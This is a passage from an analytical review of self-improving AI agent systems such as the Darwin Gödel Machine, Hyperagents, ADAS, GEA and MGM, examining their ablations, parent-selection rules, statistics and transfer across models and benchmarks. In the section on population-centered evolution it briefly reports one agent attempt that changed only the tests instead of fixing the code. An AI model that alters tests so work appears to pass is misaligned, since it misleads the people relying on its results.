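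On Polyglot, the 10-point gap is only five tasks. Three runs of the full DGM on that benchmark averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the fixed modifier's 28.0% is well below the full DGM's usual range. However, the paper gives only one figure for the fixed modifier, and a second run might have differed. If the gap is real, it is a little puzzling, given how little the evolved scaffold improved Claude's score. The agents may have become better at modifying themselves in ways that Polyglot doesn't measure. Most Polyglot tasks require writing one file from scratch, while an agent that modifies itself has to make new code work with its existing code.

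The comparison also doesn't control for spending. A full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, and a run with the fixed modifier about $10,000, although both produced 80 new agents. Part of the difference arose because more of the full DGM's agents passed the first 10 tasks, and each agent that passes is tested on at least 50 more. Zhang and colleagues argue that an expensive method that keeps improving is better than a cheaper one that stagnates. That may be right, but they did not test whether the fixed modifier would have improved further if they had spent another $12,000 on it.

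The fixed modifier, with its whole-file editing tool, was also weak. The experiment shows that a search with better modifiers beats a search with that one, but it doesn't show that the modifier has to keep improving. A useful extra comparison would have a good agent from the middle of a run make all the later changes. If that search did as well as the full DGM, a single upgrade to the modifier would explain the result.

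The comparison also doesn't test whether the benchmark score is a good guide to an agent's ability to improve itself. That would require checking whether agents with higher scores also have better children. The ablation gives only one result for the search as a whole, and the full DGM could still outperform the ablated versions if the score predicted this ability only weakly, or only for some kinds of improvement.

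### Hyperagents: an editable improvement procedure

The DGM assumes that an agent that gets better at its tasks also gets better at modifying its own code, which is most plausible when the tasks involve programming. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues give poetry as a contrasting example, because learning to write better poems does not teach an agent to modify its own code. They also regard the DGM's fixed diagnosis step as a bottleneck.

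A hyperagent is one program with two parts. The task agent solves the problems, and the meta agent modifies the program, including the meta agent itself. At the start, the task agent makes a single call to a foundation model, and the meta agent has one tool for running commands and another for editing files. The meta agent's whole instruction is to modify any part of the codebase, and it does not use the DGM's long diagnosis prompt. It also receives the location of earlier evaluation results and the number of rounds remaining.

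The search then proceeds as in the DGM, and each child's score comes from its task agent.

Letting the agents rewrite the diagnosis step made the handwritten diagnosis prompt unnecessary but brought no visible advantage in coding. On Polyglot, with the same models and 80 rounds, the median result of five runs was 34.0% on the 50-task subset, against 38.0% for the original DGM. On the full benchmark, it was 26.7% against 30.7%. The starting agents were not identical, and the difference may be due to chance.

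The experiments outside coding combined two tasks in the same run. The agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. It also writes a reward function, which is code that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour while the robot learns by trial and error. During the search, the robot has to learn to walk forward. In the final test, the agent must write a new function that makes the robot raise its body as high as possible. Each search ran for 100 rounds, and the table gives medians of five runs with 95% confidence intervals.

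| Version | Paper decisions, accuracy | Robot reward, score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Original DGM | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| DGM with a diagnosis prompt rewritten by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |

The starting agent scored zero on predicting paper decisions because it failed to give its answers in the required format, so every answer counted as wrong. Bad judgment can't explain the score, since a coin toss would be right about half the time. The paper acknowledges that part of the early improvement came from learning the format. With a fixed meta agent, the median stayed at zero, which means that most runs never learned it. The gap between 0.0 and 0.710 therefore greatly overstates how much better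 the agents became at predicting decisions.

The robot task is more informative. The default reward function scores 0.348 by rewarding height directly, which teaches the robot to stand as tall as it can. Agents from the full system almost always wrote functions that made the robot jump, which gets it higher, while agents from the hand-adapted DGM often wrote functions that only made it stand.

The full system does not differ significantly from the hand-adapted DGM on either task. The editable procedure at least matched a diagnosis prompt that a researcher had rewritten by hand, so it could save researchers from rewriting that prompt for every new field. The paper reports significant differences between the full system and the other versions, at $p < 0.05$ on a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. If that test compares five pairs of runs, its exact two-sided p-value cannot be below 0.0625, so the claim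 must depend on a one-sided test or an approximation.

### Whether a better improver transfers

The most interesting experiment measures the meta agent directly. Zhang and colleagues define improvement@k, or imp@k, as the gain that a meta agent can achieve by writing $k$ new task agents:

$$\text{imp@}k = \max_{A' \in \mathcal{A}^{(k)}} \text{score}(A') - \text{score}(A)$$

$A$ is the initial task agent, and $\mathcal{A}^{(k)}$ is the set of $k$ task agents that the search generates from it. The meta agent stays fixed throughout the test. The researchers used $k = 50$ and a task absent from the earlier runs. In this task, agents grade solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and the goal is to match the grades given by human experts.

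From each of the five earlier runs, they chose one hyperagent to transfer. The criterion was how much its descendants had improved on it:

$$G(i) = \frac{1}{|D(i)|}\sum_{j \in D(i)} (\alpha_j - \alpha_i)\, 0.6^{\,d(i,j)}$$

$D(i)$ is the set of descendants of agent $i$, $\alpha$ is an agent's score, and $d(i,j)$ is the number of generations between $i$ and $j$. The factor of 0.6 gives less weight to distant descendants, whose success depends less on agent $i$. This measure reflects an agent's ability to produce good agents much better than the agent's own benchmark score does. But the researchers applied it only after the runs ended. During the runs, the search still chose parents by their scores and number of children.

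They then transferred the whole hyperagent or only one of its parts.

| What they transferred | imp@50 in each of five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.000 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.620 |
| Both parts | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.630 |

All five meta agents from the earlier runs did far better than the original one in a field they had not encountered, which is good evidence that those runs had improved the meta agent. Agents transferred from the hand-adapted DGM had a median imp@50 of zero. Their diagnosis prompt lay outside the agent, so anything useful in it was not transferred.

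It is less clear what the meta agents had learned. The starting grader again scored zero because of its output format, so a meta agent that had learned to check for this fault could achieve much of the gain by fixing it. Another experiment started from ProofAutoGrader, a human-designed grader that already gave valid answers. After 200 rounds with a transferred meta agent, accuracy on the full set of problems rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. This improved on a good design, but by far less than 0.63.

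Zhang and colleagues attribute the transfer to general features that the meta agents had added to themselves, such as a record of scores across generations and a memory file for conclusions and plans. In one set of notes from the paper-review task, a meta agent compared a version that rejected too many papers with a later one that accepted 94% of them, and proposed explicit criteria for rejection. Other added code checks whether nearly all the predictions are the same. These features would plausibly help in any field, but the evidence that they explain the transfer comes only from reading the code and notes. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the transfer experiment without the memory or the score record to measure how much each contributed.

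In one side experiment, the agents could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which started as random choice. They arrived at well-known methods for balancing strong parents against those that had rarely been tried. The average score over the two non-coding tasks was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the agents' rule, and 0.532 with the researchers' own rule. None of these differences was significant.

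### Continued improvement or acceleration

The rise in imp@50 from about zero to 0.63 is the closest of these results to acceleration, because a better meta agent produced more progress in the same number of rounds. But the process would keep accelerating only if better meta agents repeatedly produced still better ones. The test kept the meta agent fixed, so it could measure only how good the meta agent's task agents were.

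A longer experiment did let the meta agents keep changing. After 200 rounds of learning to grade Olympiad solutions, searches that began with a transferred hyperagent reached a median score of 0.640, not significantly higher than the 0.610 reached by searches that began with the original one. The transferred agents made faster progress at first, but the others nearly caught up. If improvements to the meta agents had compounded, the gap should have widened. A limit on the attainable score could have hidden some compounding, since the human-designed grader scored only 0.670 on the same test.

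Faster progress per round could also simply reflect more computing, because an evolved meta agent may make more model calls in each round than its ancestor did, up to a time limit. A stronger test would be to give meta agents from several points in one lineage the same task and computing budget, and see whether the later ones are better at producing both task agents and meta agents.

In the DGM's results, a search with changing editors went further than one with a poor fixed editor. That would happen even if each improvement to the editor mattered less than the last, so these results don't settle the matter either. Zhang and colleagues state in *Hyperagents* that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement, and that progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds. So far, self-reference has let searches continue longer and start faster on a new task, but no experiment here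 has shown the gains growing from one round of self-improvement to the next.

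## How parents are chosen and old variants kept

Each round of a search starts from one or more existing variants, so the rule for choosing these parents determines what later changes can build on. A search that always chooses the highest scorer can get stuck on one design, but choosing more widely uses many rounds on weak variants. The search can also choose only from the variants it has kept.

### Promptbreeder's tournaments

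Promptbreeder chooses parents by binary tournament. In each generation, it pairs the 50 bundles at random and replaces the loser of each pair with a mutated copy of the winner.

The outcome depends only on which bundle in a pair scores higher, so a win by one question has the same effect as a win by thirty. If the scores are accurate, the best bundle always wins, the worst always loses, and one in the middle wins about half the time. A weak bundle can survive if it is paired with a weaker one, which preserves some variety. The rule also still works when all the scores are close.

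The disadvantage of overwriting the loser is that it can never become a parent again, even if it lost through bad luck. Suppose one prompt would answer 80% of all the training questions correctly and another 75%, and the program scores each on its own random batch of 100. The worse prompt will win roughly one time in five, and the program will then overwrite the better one. Fernando and colleagues keep a history of the best prompts in each line of descent, but only to show it to the model when the lineage operator runs.

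### Showing the model every earlier design

ADAS keeps every agent, so after 25 rounds on the ARC puzzles the archive holds 30 designs. In each round, the meta agent reads the whole archive and decides which ideas to reuse, without the program picking a parent for it.

Hu and colleagues credit the growing archive with much of the search's progress. For example, after the meta agent designed an agent in round 3 that combined several refined answers, later designs tended to do the same. But this resemblance doesn't show that the archive made the designs better. The meta agent might have produced equally good designs without seeing the earlier ones, since the human-written seeds already contained the parts.

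El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, tested this by running three versions of an ADAS-style search that differed only in which designs the meta agent could read. In the first, it read every earlier design, as in ADAS. In the second, it read only the seven designs in the starting library, so it learned nothing from the search. In the third, it read the seven highest-scoring designs so far. The table shows how the agent with the highest score on the training questions in each version performed on separate test questions, averaged over three runs.

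| Benchmark | Best starting design | All earlier designs | Starting designs only | Best seven so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, reading comprehension | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| MGSM, maths in several languages | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU, questions from many subjects | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

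Reading the full archive gave worse results on all four benchmarks than ignoring everything the search had found. Most of the difference came from MGSM, where results varied considerably between runs, and the gaps on the other three benchmarks were under two points, so the safest conclusion is that the full archive brought no visible benefit. El and colleagues did not test ARC, the benchmark on which Hu and colleagues had traced how earlier agents served as stepping stones to later ones.

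El and colleagues recommend showing the meta agent the best designs, but their evidence is mixed. On the training questions, this version's best agents averaged 60.3%, against 60.0% for the version that saw only the starting designs. On the test questions, it did slightly worse on average. It produced good agents more consistently, with its best 15 averaging 53.1% on the training questions, compared with 51.2% for starting designs only and 44.0% for the full archive. However, its agents tended to succeed on the same questions, and the agents from the version that saw only the starting designs together solved the most questions.

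These results are about what a model should read when it designs an agent. They do not show that a search should delete old variants, because a program can store a variant without putting it in every prompt.

### The DGM's selection formula

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the program picks parents from the archive by weighted random sampling, and the agent that makes each change doesn't see the rest of the archive.

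Zhang and colleagues calculate the weight of agent $i$ from its benchmark score $\alpha_i$, written as a fraction, and the number $n_i$ of its children that can still edit code:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha_i - 0.5)}}, \qquad h_i = \frac{1}{1 + n_i}, \qquad p_i = \frac{s_i h_i}{\sum_j s_j h_j}$$

The first factor, $s_i$, increases with the agent's score, and the second, $h_i$, decreases with its number of working children. The agent's chance of selection, $p_i$, is its share of the total weight. Agents with a perfect score are ineligible because they have no failures to learn from.

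An example archive has three agents. Agent A scores 0.5 and has no children, B scores 0.2 and has no children, and C scores 0.5 and has four working children.

| Agent | $s$ | $h$ | $s \times h$ | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 1.0 | 0.500 | 77% |
| B | 0.047 | 1.0 | 0.047 | 7% |
| C | 0.500 | 0.2 | 0.100 | 15% |

A and C have the same score, but C is only a fifth as likely to become a parent because the search has already explored changes to it. B's score is 40% of A's, but B is less than a tenth as likely to be chosen because the curve is steep below 0.5. An agent that scores 0.5 remains more likely to be chosen than a childless agent that scores 0.2 until it has ten working children. The rule therefore favours good agents quite strongly, but any agent that still has something to fix can be chosen.

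Zhang and colleagues call $h$ a "novelty bonus", but it depends on how many working children an agent has, not on how unusual its design is. Two nearly identical agents both get the full bonus if neither has children. An agent whose children are all broken also keeps the full bonus, so the search may waste more rounds on it.

### What the archive contributed

Zhang and colleagues compared this rule with two simpler ones. The first keeps no archive and always changes the latest agent that still works. The second, which they call DGM Greedy, keeps the archive but always changes the agent with the highest score. It reproduces SICA's approach.

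| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50-task subset |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, before any search | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive, latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Archive, always the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |

Without an archive, the search barely improved on SWE-bench and did not improve at all on Polyglot. This version also lacks selection by score. It continues from each working child whether the child scores better or worse than its parent, so scores don't affect which agent comes next. The result shows that changes without selection produce almost no improvement, which is true of most evolutionary searches.

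The greedy version is a better test of whether a search should explore lower-scoring agents, because it always builds on the highest-scoring agent so far. It achieved about two thirds of the full DGM's gain on each benchmark. The remaining third appears to come from choosing parents more widely.

The history of the best SWE-bench agent suggests how this benefit could arise. Two of its ancestors, created in rounds 4 and 56, scored below their parents. A greedy search would not have built on either of them while a higher-scoring agent was available.

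The successful path went through lower-scoring agents, but another path might have reached an equally good agent without a dip. The dips may also be partly measurement error, since most agents attempted only 60 tasks. In that case, the archive was still useful because it kept good agents that had scored low by chance.

Zhang and colleagues also point to agent 24, a key innovation from which many later agents descend. Because agent 24 stayed available as a parent, the search could try many changes to its successful design. A search that always continued from its latest agent might have tried only one. The number of descendants is weaker evidence of the innovation's importance than it looks, because the selection formula gives any high-scoring agent more chances to have children. Two agents with equally useful designs could have very different numbers of descendants if one appeared earlier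 or got a luckier score.

### How much single runs can prove

The comparison between the full DGM and the greedy version depends on very few runs. Zhang and colleagues repeated only the full DGM on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7%, far above the greedy version's 30.0%. If greedy runs vary as little as full ones, chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

However, greedy runs may well vary more. A search that always builds on the leader depends heavily on which agent takes the lead early, while the lottery spreads its changes over several lineages. Three runs also give a very rough estimate of the variation. If results follow a bell curve, as is usually assumed, their measured standard deviation of 2.3 points is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 1 to 14 points. On SWE-bench, no version was run more than once, so the 10-point gap could reflect one lucky search and one unlucky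 one.

The 80 agents in a run share ancestors, so they can't replace repeated runs. The single runs are strong evidence that the DGM can reach 50.0% on these tasks, since it did. They are moderate evidence that its selection rule beats a greedy one, but very weak evidence of the size of the advantage. In a side experiment in *Hyperagents*, a handwritten selection rule did not differ significantly from choosing parents at random, which is another reason for caution.

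### Sharing experience between lineages

In the DGM, a discovery passes only from parent to child. If one branch develops a better editing tool and another develops a better way to run tests, no agent gets both unless one branch rediscovers the other's improvement. Promptbreeder's crossover could copy a whole prompt from another bundle, but copying part of one agent's code into another's repository is more likely to break something. Several systems from 2026 therefore share records of what other agents did and let each agent write its own version of a useful idea.

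Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, argue that agents don't need to inherit only from their ancestors, as most animals do, because software can exchange logs and tools directly. Their system, GEA, selects two parents in each round. It ranks the agents in the archive by

$$\text{priority}(i) = \alpha_i \sqrt{\text{nov}(i)}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is again the agent's score and $\text{nov}(i)$ is its novelty. To calculate novelty, the program lists the test tasks that each agent solved and failed. It then measures how far the agent's list is from those of the four most similar agents, using cosine distance, which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for agents that solved no task in common. An agent with a score of 0.5 and a novelty of 0.09 has a priority of 0.15, so it ranks above an agent with a score of 0.6 and a novelty of 0.04, whose priority is 0.12.

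GEA measures how an agent's abilities differ from those of other agents, which the DGM's bonus does not. An agent that solves very few tasks will also look different, and GEA partly corrects for this by multiplying the measure by the agent's score. It always picks the two highest-ranked agents as parents rather than sampling at random, and it doesn't penalize agents for having many children.

Both parents' records then go into a common pool, which contains each parent's past code changes, its attempt at a randomly chosen task that it failed, the log of that attempt and the test result. In each parent's reflection step, o1 reads the whole pool and proposes a change to that parent's code. Each parent produces one child, which may use an idea from the other parent's lineage.

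Weng and colleagues compared GEA with their own implementation of the DGM. Both produced 60 agents for SWE-bench and 40 for Polyglot, and both switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the last part of the run. GEA's best agent scored 71.0% on SWE-bench, compared with 56.7% for the DGM, and 88.3% on Polyglot, compared with 68.3%. The change of model affected both systems equally, but it makes their total gains a poor measure of what either search achieved. The systems also differ in how they choose parents, as well as in what information they share, so sharing may not explain all of GEA's advantage.

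*Mendel Gödel Machine* (MGM; Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds on the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates a possible parent by the results of its whole clade (the agent and all its descendants). MGM chooses parents the same way but adds two kinds of change to the usual one, which is based on a single failure.

- In *reaction-norm mutation*, the agent compares its own attempts at two tasks and looks for a weakness that affects both. In biology, a reaction norm is the pattern of how one genotype turns out in different environments.
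- In *cross-lineage hybridization*, the agent compares its attempt at a task with that of an agent from another lineage. If the other agent succeeded, the failing agent tries to identify what made the difference and write something similar into its own code.

The second kind needs two agents that have attempted the same task. When MGM picks the next task to run, it gives extra weight to tasks that some agent has already failed, which makes such pairs more common.

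Liu and colleagues explain the expected benefit with a simple model. An agent consists of many parts, each either correct or faulty, and a task succeeds only if all the parts it needs are correct. The chance that an edit repairs a fault is

$$p = s \cdot \Pr(\text{the suspected part is faulty})$$

where $s$ is the chance of a successful repair once the agent has found a faulty part. Suppose that a failed task depends on ten parts and one is faulty. A guess based on this failure alone finds the fault one time in ten. If a second task fails because of the same fault and the two tasks have only three parts in common, the chance rises to one in three. The comparison misleads the agent if the tasks failed for different reasons, a case that their proof excludes by assuming sound evidence. Their computer simulations likewise take the better repair rate as given, so they show what would follow from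 this advantage and not whether real agents have it.

Liu and colleagues compared MGM with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, giving both the same starting agent, model (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B) and number of evaluations and new agents. On a subset of SWE-bench, the starting agent scored 68.3%, the Huxley-Gödel Machine 73.3% and MGM 78.3%. On a subset of Polyglot, the scores were 50.8%, 77.9% and 93.2%, in the same order.

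Removing either new kind of change reduced the Polyglot result considerably, to 79.7% without reaction-norm mutation and 74.6% without hybridization. The version without hybridization scored below the Huxley-Gödel Machine, although it still had one more kind of change than that system. The difference is about two tasks and may well be due to chance. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited the number of independent runs, so the ablation is stronger evidence for combining the two than for ranking them.

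### What a population solves and what its best agent solves

GEA and MGM each base a change on the records of one or two agents, although by the end of a search dozens of others may have attempted the same tasks. In *The View from Nowhere*, Yan, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured what the best agent was missing by subtracting its score from population coverage, the share of tasks that at least one agent in the search has solved. In one GEA run on 60 SWE-bench tasks, the population had solved nine more tasks than its best agent, a gap of 15 percentage points.

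Part of such a gap is luck. An agent that solves a task half the time may fail it when scored, but if 20 agents attempt the task, at least one is likely to succeed. Yan and colleagues ran GEA's best Polyglot agent five times on the same 60 tasks. It solved 92.0% on average, but it solved every task in at least one of the five runs. Repeating one agent produced an 8-point gap without any difference in design, so the coverage gap is an upper limit on what the best agent could learn from the others.

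Population-centered evolution (PCE) chooses parents by GEA's rule but bases the diagnosis on different evidence. For each parent, it picks a task and collects the records of all the agents that have attempted it, including agents that may not become parents. A program counts the outcomes, then a language model compares the successful and unsuccessful attempts, writes an observation of at most 60 words and names up to three files to inspect. The diagnosis step checks this observation against the parent's own code and log before proposing a change.

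In one case, the records contained 17 attempts at a task from Django, a web framework. Six solved it, ten submitted no changes, and one changed only the tests. Allowing more retries in earlier agents had not reliably prevented empty submissions. Comparing these records led the diagnosis to the code that ends an attempt, which never checked whether the agent had changed anything. The child agent added this check and a limited number of repair attempts. Yan and colleagues contrast this with a diagnosis based on only one parent's attempt, which led to added instructions about verifying the work.

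Yan and colleagues compared PCE with GEA using the same models, starting agent and selection rule, with 20 new agents per run. They ran each method twice on SWE-bench and three times on Polyglot.

| Average over runs, 60 tasks | GEA | PCE |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, solved by at least one agent | 84.2% | 85.0% |
| SWE-bench, best agent | 70.0% | 75.0% |
| SWE-bench, gap in points | 14.2 | 10.0 |
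| Polyglot, solved by at least one agent | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Polyglot, best agent | 85.6% | 99.4% |
| Polyglot, gap in points | 14.4 | 0.6 |

PCE's worst run beat GEA's best on both benchmarks, which is much better evidence than comparing one run of each. The Polyglot gap nearly disappeared partly because a lucky score was selected. The PCE agent that solved all 60 tasks during the search averaged 96.0% when tested five more times. On Polyglot tasks that neither search had used, PCE's agent solved 160 of 165 and GEA's solved 149. The difference was smaller on unused SWE-bench tasks, where PCE's agent solved 102 of 140 and GEA's solved 98.

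Another experiment on Polyglot helps explain why reading all earlier designs did not help in El and colleagues' test. The best agent solved 56 of the 60 tasks when the diagnosis step received a separate summary of every agent's attempt, and 59 or 60 when it received only the outcome counts, only the observation, or both. This suggests that a comparison across the population is more useful than more individual records. The evidence is limited because each version was run once and the best agent doesn't represent the rest. The median child solved 42 tasks with outcome counts alone and 50 with separate summaries.

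The family trees from these runs also complicate the case for choosing a wide range of parents. In the main GEA run on Polyglot, a single agent from the second generation was a parent of 14 of the 16 later children. PCE also returned repeatedly to one early agent in two of its three runs. PCE's largest improvements came from parents that had solved 42, 37 and 41 tasks, fewer than the median agent at the time. Their children solved 17 to 19 more tasks than they had, while no GEA child gained more than eight. In these short searches, a better diagnosis of an ordinary parent led to more progress than a varied set of parents did.

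## What the searches improved, and how fast

The published gains range from a point or two to more than a doubling of the starting score. A search that starts from a clumsy prompt or a bare agent has more room to improve than one that starts from a good design, and the models also improved a great deal between 2023 and 2026. A final score therefore means little unless the reader also knows the model, the tasks and the starting score.

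### Prompts and short programs

Fernando and colleagues ran Promptbreeder with PaLM 2-L, a large Google model from 2023. Its best prompt scored 83.9% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Plan-and-Solve, a hand-written prompt that tells the model to plan before solving the problem, scored 60.5% with the same model. Optimization by PROmpting (OPRO), a much simpler automatic search from the same year, achieved most of that gain, reaching 80.2% with a single fixed instruction for writing new prompts.

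OPRO's best prompt told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, while Promptbreeder's was the single word "SOLUTION". That word contains no advice about arithmetic, so it presumably works because PaLM 2-L had learned to follow such a heading with a worked answer. A person would have had little reason to try it, and there is little reason to expect it to help a different model.

On each of eight sets of arithmetic and commonsense questions, Promptbreeder beat the better of two Plan-and-Solve prompts, by 1.7 to 23.4 points. The gains were smallest on the three sets where the hand-written prompt scored above 85%. On the hate-speech dataset ETHOS, a pair of long evolved prompts scored 89%, compared with 80% for a one-line hand-written prompt.

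With an earlier method, Automatic Prompt Engineer, prompt quality levelled off after about three rounds of search, so its developers abandoned repeated rounds. Promptbreeder's scores kept rising throughout the run that Fernando and colleagues show, and they attribute this to the variety their method maintains.

For ADAS, Hu and colleagues used GPT-4 to design the agents and the cheaper GPT-3.5 to run them. The table compares the best agent from each search with the best of several human designs and a prompt that OPRO optimised.

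| Test questions | Best human design | OPRO's prompt | ADAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, grid puzzles | 8.0% | – | 13.7% |
| DROP, reading comprehension (F1 score) | 65.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
| MGSM, maths in several languages | 39.0% | 30.6% | 53.4% |
| MMLU, questions from many subjects | 65.9% | 67.6% | 69.6% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 31.6% | 32.9% | 34.6% |

ADAS's search helped most with reading and maths. On MMLU and GPQA, its 95% confidence intervals overlap with those of the best human design. A scaffold can help a model catch reasoning errors, but it can't supply facts the model never learned. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge to answer many of the MMLU and GPQA questions.

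The ARC result is modest. Hu and colleagues used only puzzles from the easier public set with grids no larger than five by five, and 13.7% of the 60 test puzzles is about eight. The large gains on DROP and MGSM may also be hard to reproduce. El and colleagues' ADAS-style search started with designs that scored about as well as Hu and colleagues' best human designs, but with the full archive as context it reached only 71.9 on DROP and 41.2% on MGSM. Differences in the set-up may explain part of the gap.

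### Coding agents

In 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score on SWE-bench from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, with o3-mini working on the tasks, its score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on a 50-task subset and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The best SWE-bench agent descends from one that the search created in round 56, so useful changes were still appearing in the last 24 rounds.

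The best agents that Zhang and colleagues describe have an editing tool that can show chosen lines and replace single strings, which keeps irrelevant code out of the model's limited input. These agents also make several attempts at a task and have a model choose among them, and they can consider earlier attempts when writing a new one.

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) reports similar progress for its agent, SICA, which rose from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified while its average time per problem fell slightly. Much of the early improvement came from faster file editing and lower running costs, which ordinary SWE-bench scores reflect less. Some of the 36-point gain may therefore come from finishing tasks on which earlier, slower versions ran out of time or money.

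Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison found that self-improvement worked best on long, multi-step tasks, where the model had more to gain from a scaffold's structure and guidance. There is less to gain on reasoning problems that a model can already answer in a single call. They also had trouble getting the agent to propose changes that were both new and feasible. Because each version builds on earlier ones, a few poor early ideas could hold back the whole run.

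### The effect of starting with a bare agent

Zhang and colleagues kept the DGM's first agent simple so that any self-improvement would be easy to see. This is a sensible way to test whether the search works, but it makes the 30-point gain a poor guide to how much the search could improve an agent that people already use.

Human-built agents are a better comparison. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, scored 51.0% on the same 200 SWE-bench tasks with the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That is two tasks more than the DGM's 50.0%, and Zhang and colleagues describe the two agents as comparable. The search had raised the model's score about as high as human developers had. It did so without an engineer choosing each feature, although the instructions for diagnosing failures contained plenty of human advice. The best closed-source agents still scored higher.

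On Polyglot, the DGM's best agent scored far above Aider. The comparison allowed only one attempt, which may have favoured the DGM. Its agents had evolved under that rule, while Aider's makers had tuned Aider for the two attempts the leaderboard allows.

A more demanding experiment would have started from OpenHands and tested whether 80 rounds could improve on it. Without such a run, the DGM's results show that a search can rediscover roughly what good engineers knew in early 2025, but not that it can go further.

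### Whether the improvements carry over

If a search has found a better way to organise an agent's work, the new scaffold should also help with other models and tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested this by changing either the model or the benchmark without evolving the scaffold further.

| Where the agent evolved | Where they tested it | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
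| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

In the first and most striking result, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0% of tasks with the starting agent, slightly fewer than the 20.0% solved by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older and weaker model. The bare scaffold was evidently holding the newer model back, so much of its 40.5-point gain reflects how poorly the starting agent suited it. The gain is still evidence of transfer, because the evolved scaffold removed a handicap that had not arisen during the search.

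The agent that evolved on Polyglot did much worse, solving about three more of the 225 tasks than the starting agent did with each of the two Claude models. These two results give almost no support to Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the DGM's improvements generalise across models.

Together, the rows suggest that the Polyglot search mostly found changes that help o3-mini. Its agent improved Claude's scores little on either benchmark. But the agent evolved on SWE-bench with Claude raised o3-mini's Polyglot score to 28.9%, close to the 30.7% reached by the agent evolved on Polyglot. The starting scaffold may have lacked something that o3-mini needed but the Claude models didn't, and both searches may have added it. Polyglot's tasks involve only one file, so they may also have created little selection pressure for tools that find and edit code across a large project.

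Transfer between programming languages worked better. Zhang and colleagues ran one search on only Polyglot's Python tasks, then tested the resulting agent on the other languages. It did somewhat worse there than an agent evolved on all the languages, but far better than the starting agent or Aider.

ADAS has a similarly mixed record. Hu and colleagues tested the three best agents from the MGSM search on other benchmarks. On GSM8K, the best of them scored 69.5%, compared with 43.6% for the best human design, and on GSM-Hard, a version with more awkward numbers, it scored 31.2% compared with 18.0%. All three also beat the human designs on reading comprehension. On MMLU, however, they scored between 62.4% and 67.0%, compared with 65.9% for the best human design, and the agent that was best at maths scored lowest of the three.

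The ranking of the ADAS agents changed with the model that ran them. On ARC, the agent that scored best with GPT-3.5 reached 38.7% with Claude Sonnet, slightly below the 39.3% of a simple human-designed agent that criticises and revises its own answers. The agent that ranked third with GPT-3.5 reached 48.3% with Claude Sonnet. Hu and colleagues explain that GPT-3.5 was poor at judging and refining answers, so it needed an elaborate feedback mechanism, while stronger models did better with simpler feedback and more rounds of revision. A search on a cheap model can therefore find useful designs, but they still have to be retested on the model that will do the work.

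The Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM) has some of the best transfer results so far. Liu and colleagues evolved a scaffold on SWE-bench with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then ran it with two DeepSeek models. The score rose from 50.0% to 66.7% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 45.0% to 75.0% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. As with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that gained the most was a strong one that had done surprisingly badly in the starting agent.

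The agents evolved on Polyglot were also tested on subsets of two other benchmarks, without further evolution. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repairs in larger projects, the starting agent scored 16.7%, MGM's agent scored 26.7%, and the agent from the Huxley-Gödel Machine, the search that MGM builds on, scored 13.3%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the three scored 41.7%, 55.0% and 43.3%, in the same order. Both evolved agents had gained more than 25 points on Polyglot, but only MGM's was clearly better than the starting agent on the other benchmarks, so a large gain on the benchmark used for the search does not guarantee a gain on another.

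### Extra attempts at answer time

Some of the features that these searches discover make the agent use more computation on each task. An agent that makes five attempts and picks one will often beat an agent that makes one, even if it is no better at any single attempt. This benefit doesn't require an evolutionary search. Zhang and colleagues did not report how their starting agent would have done with the same number of attempts as the best evolved one, so the DGM's results don't show how much of the improvement came from better tools and how much from more attempts.

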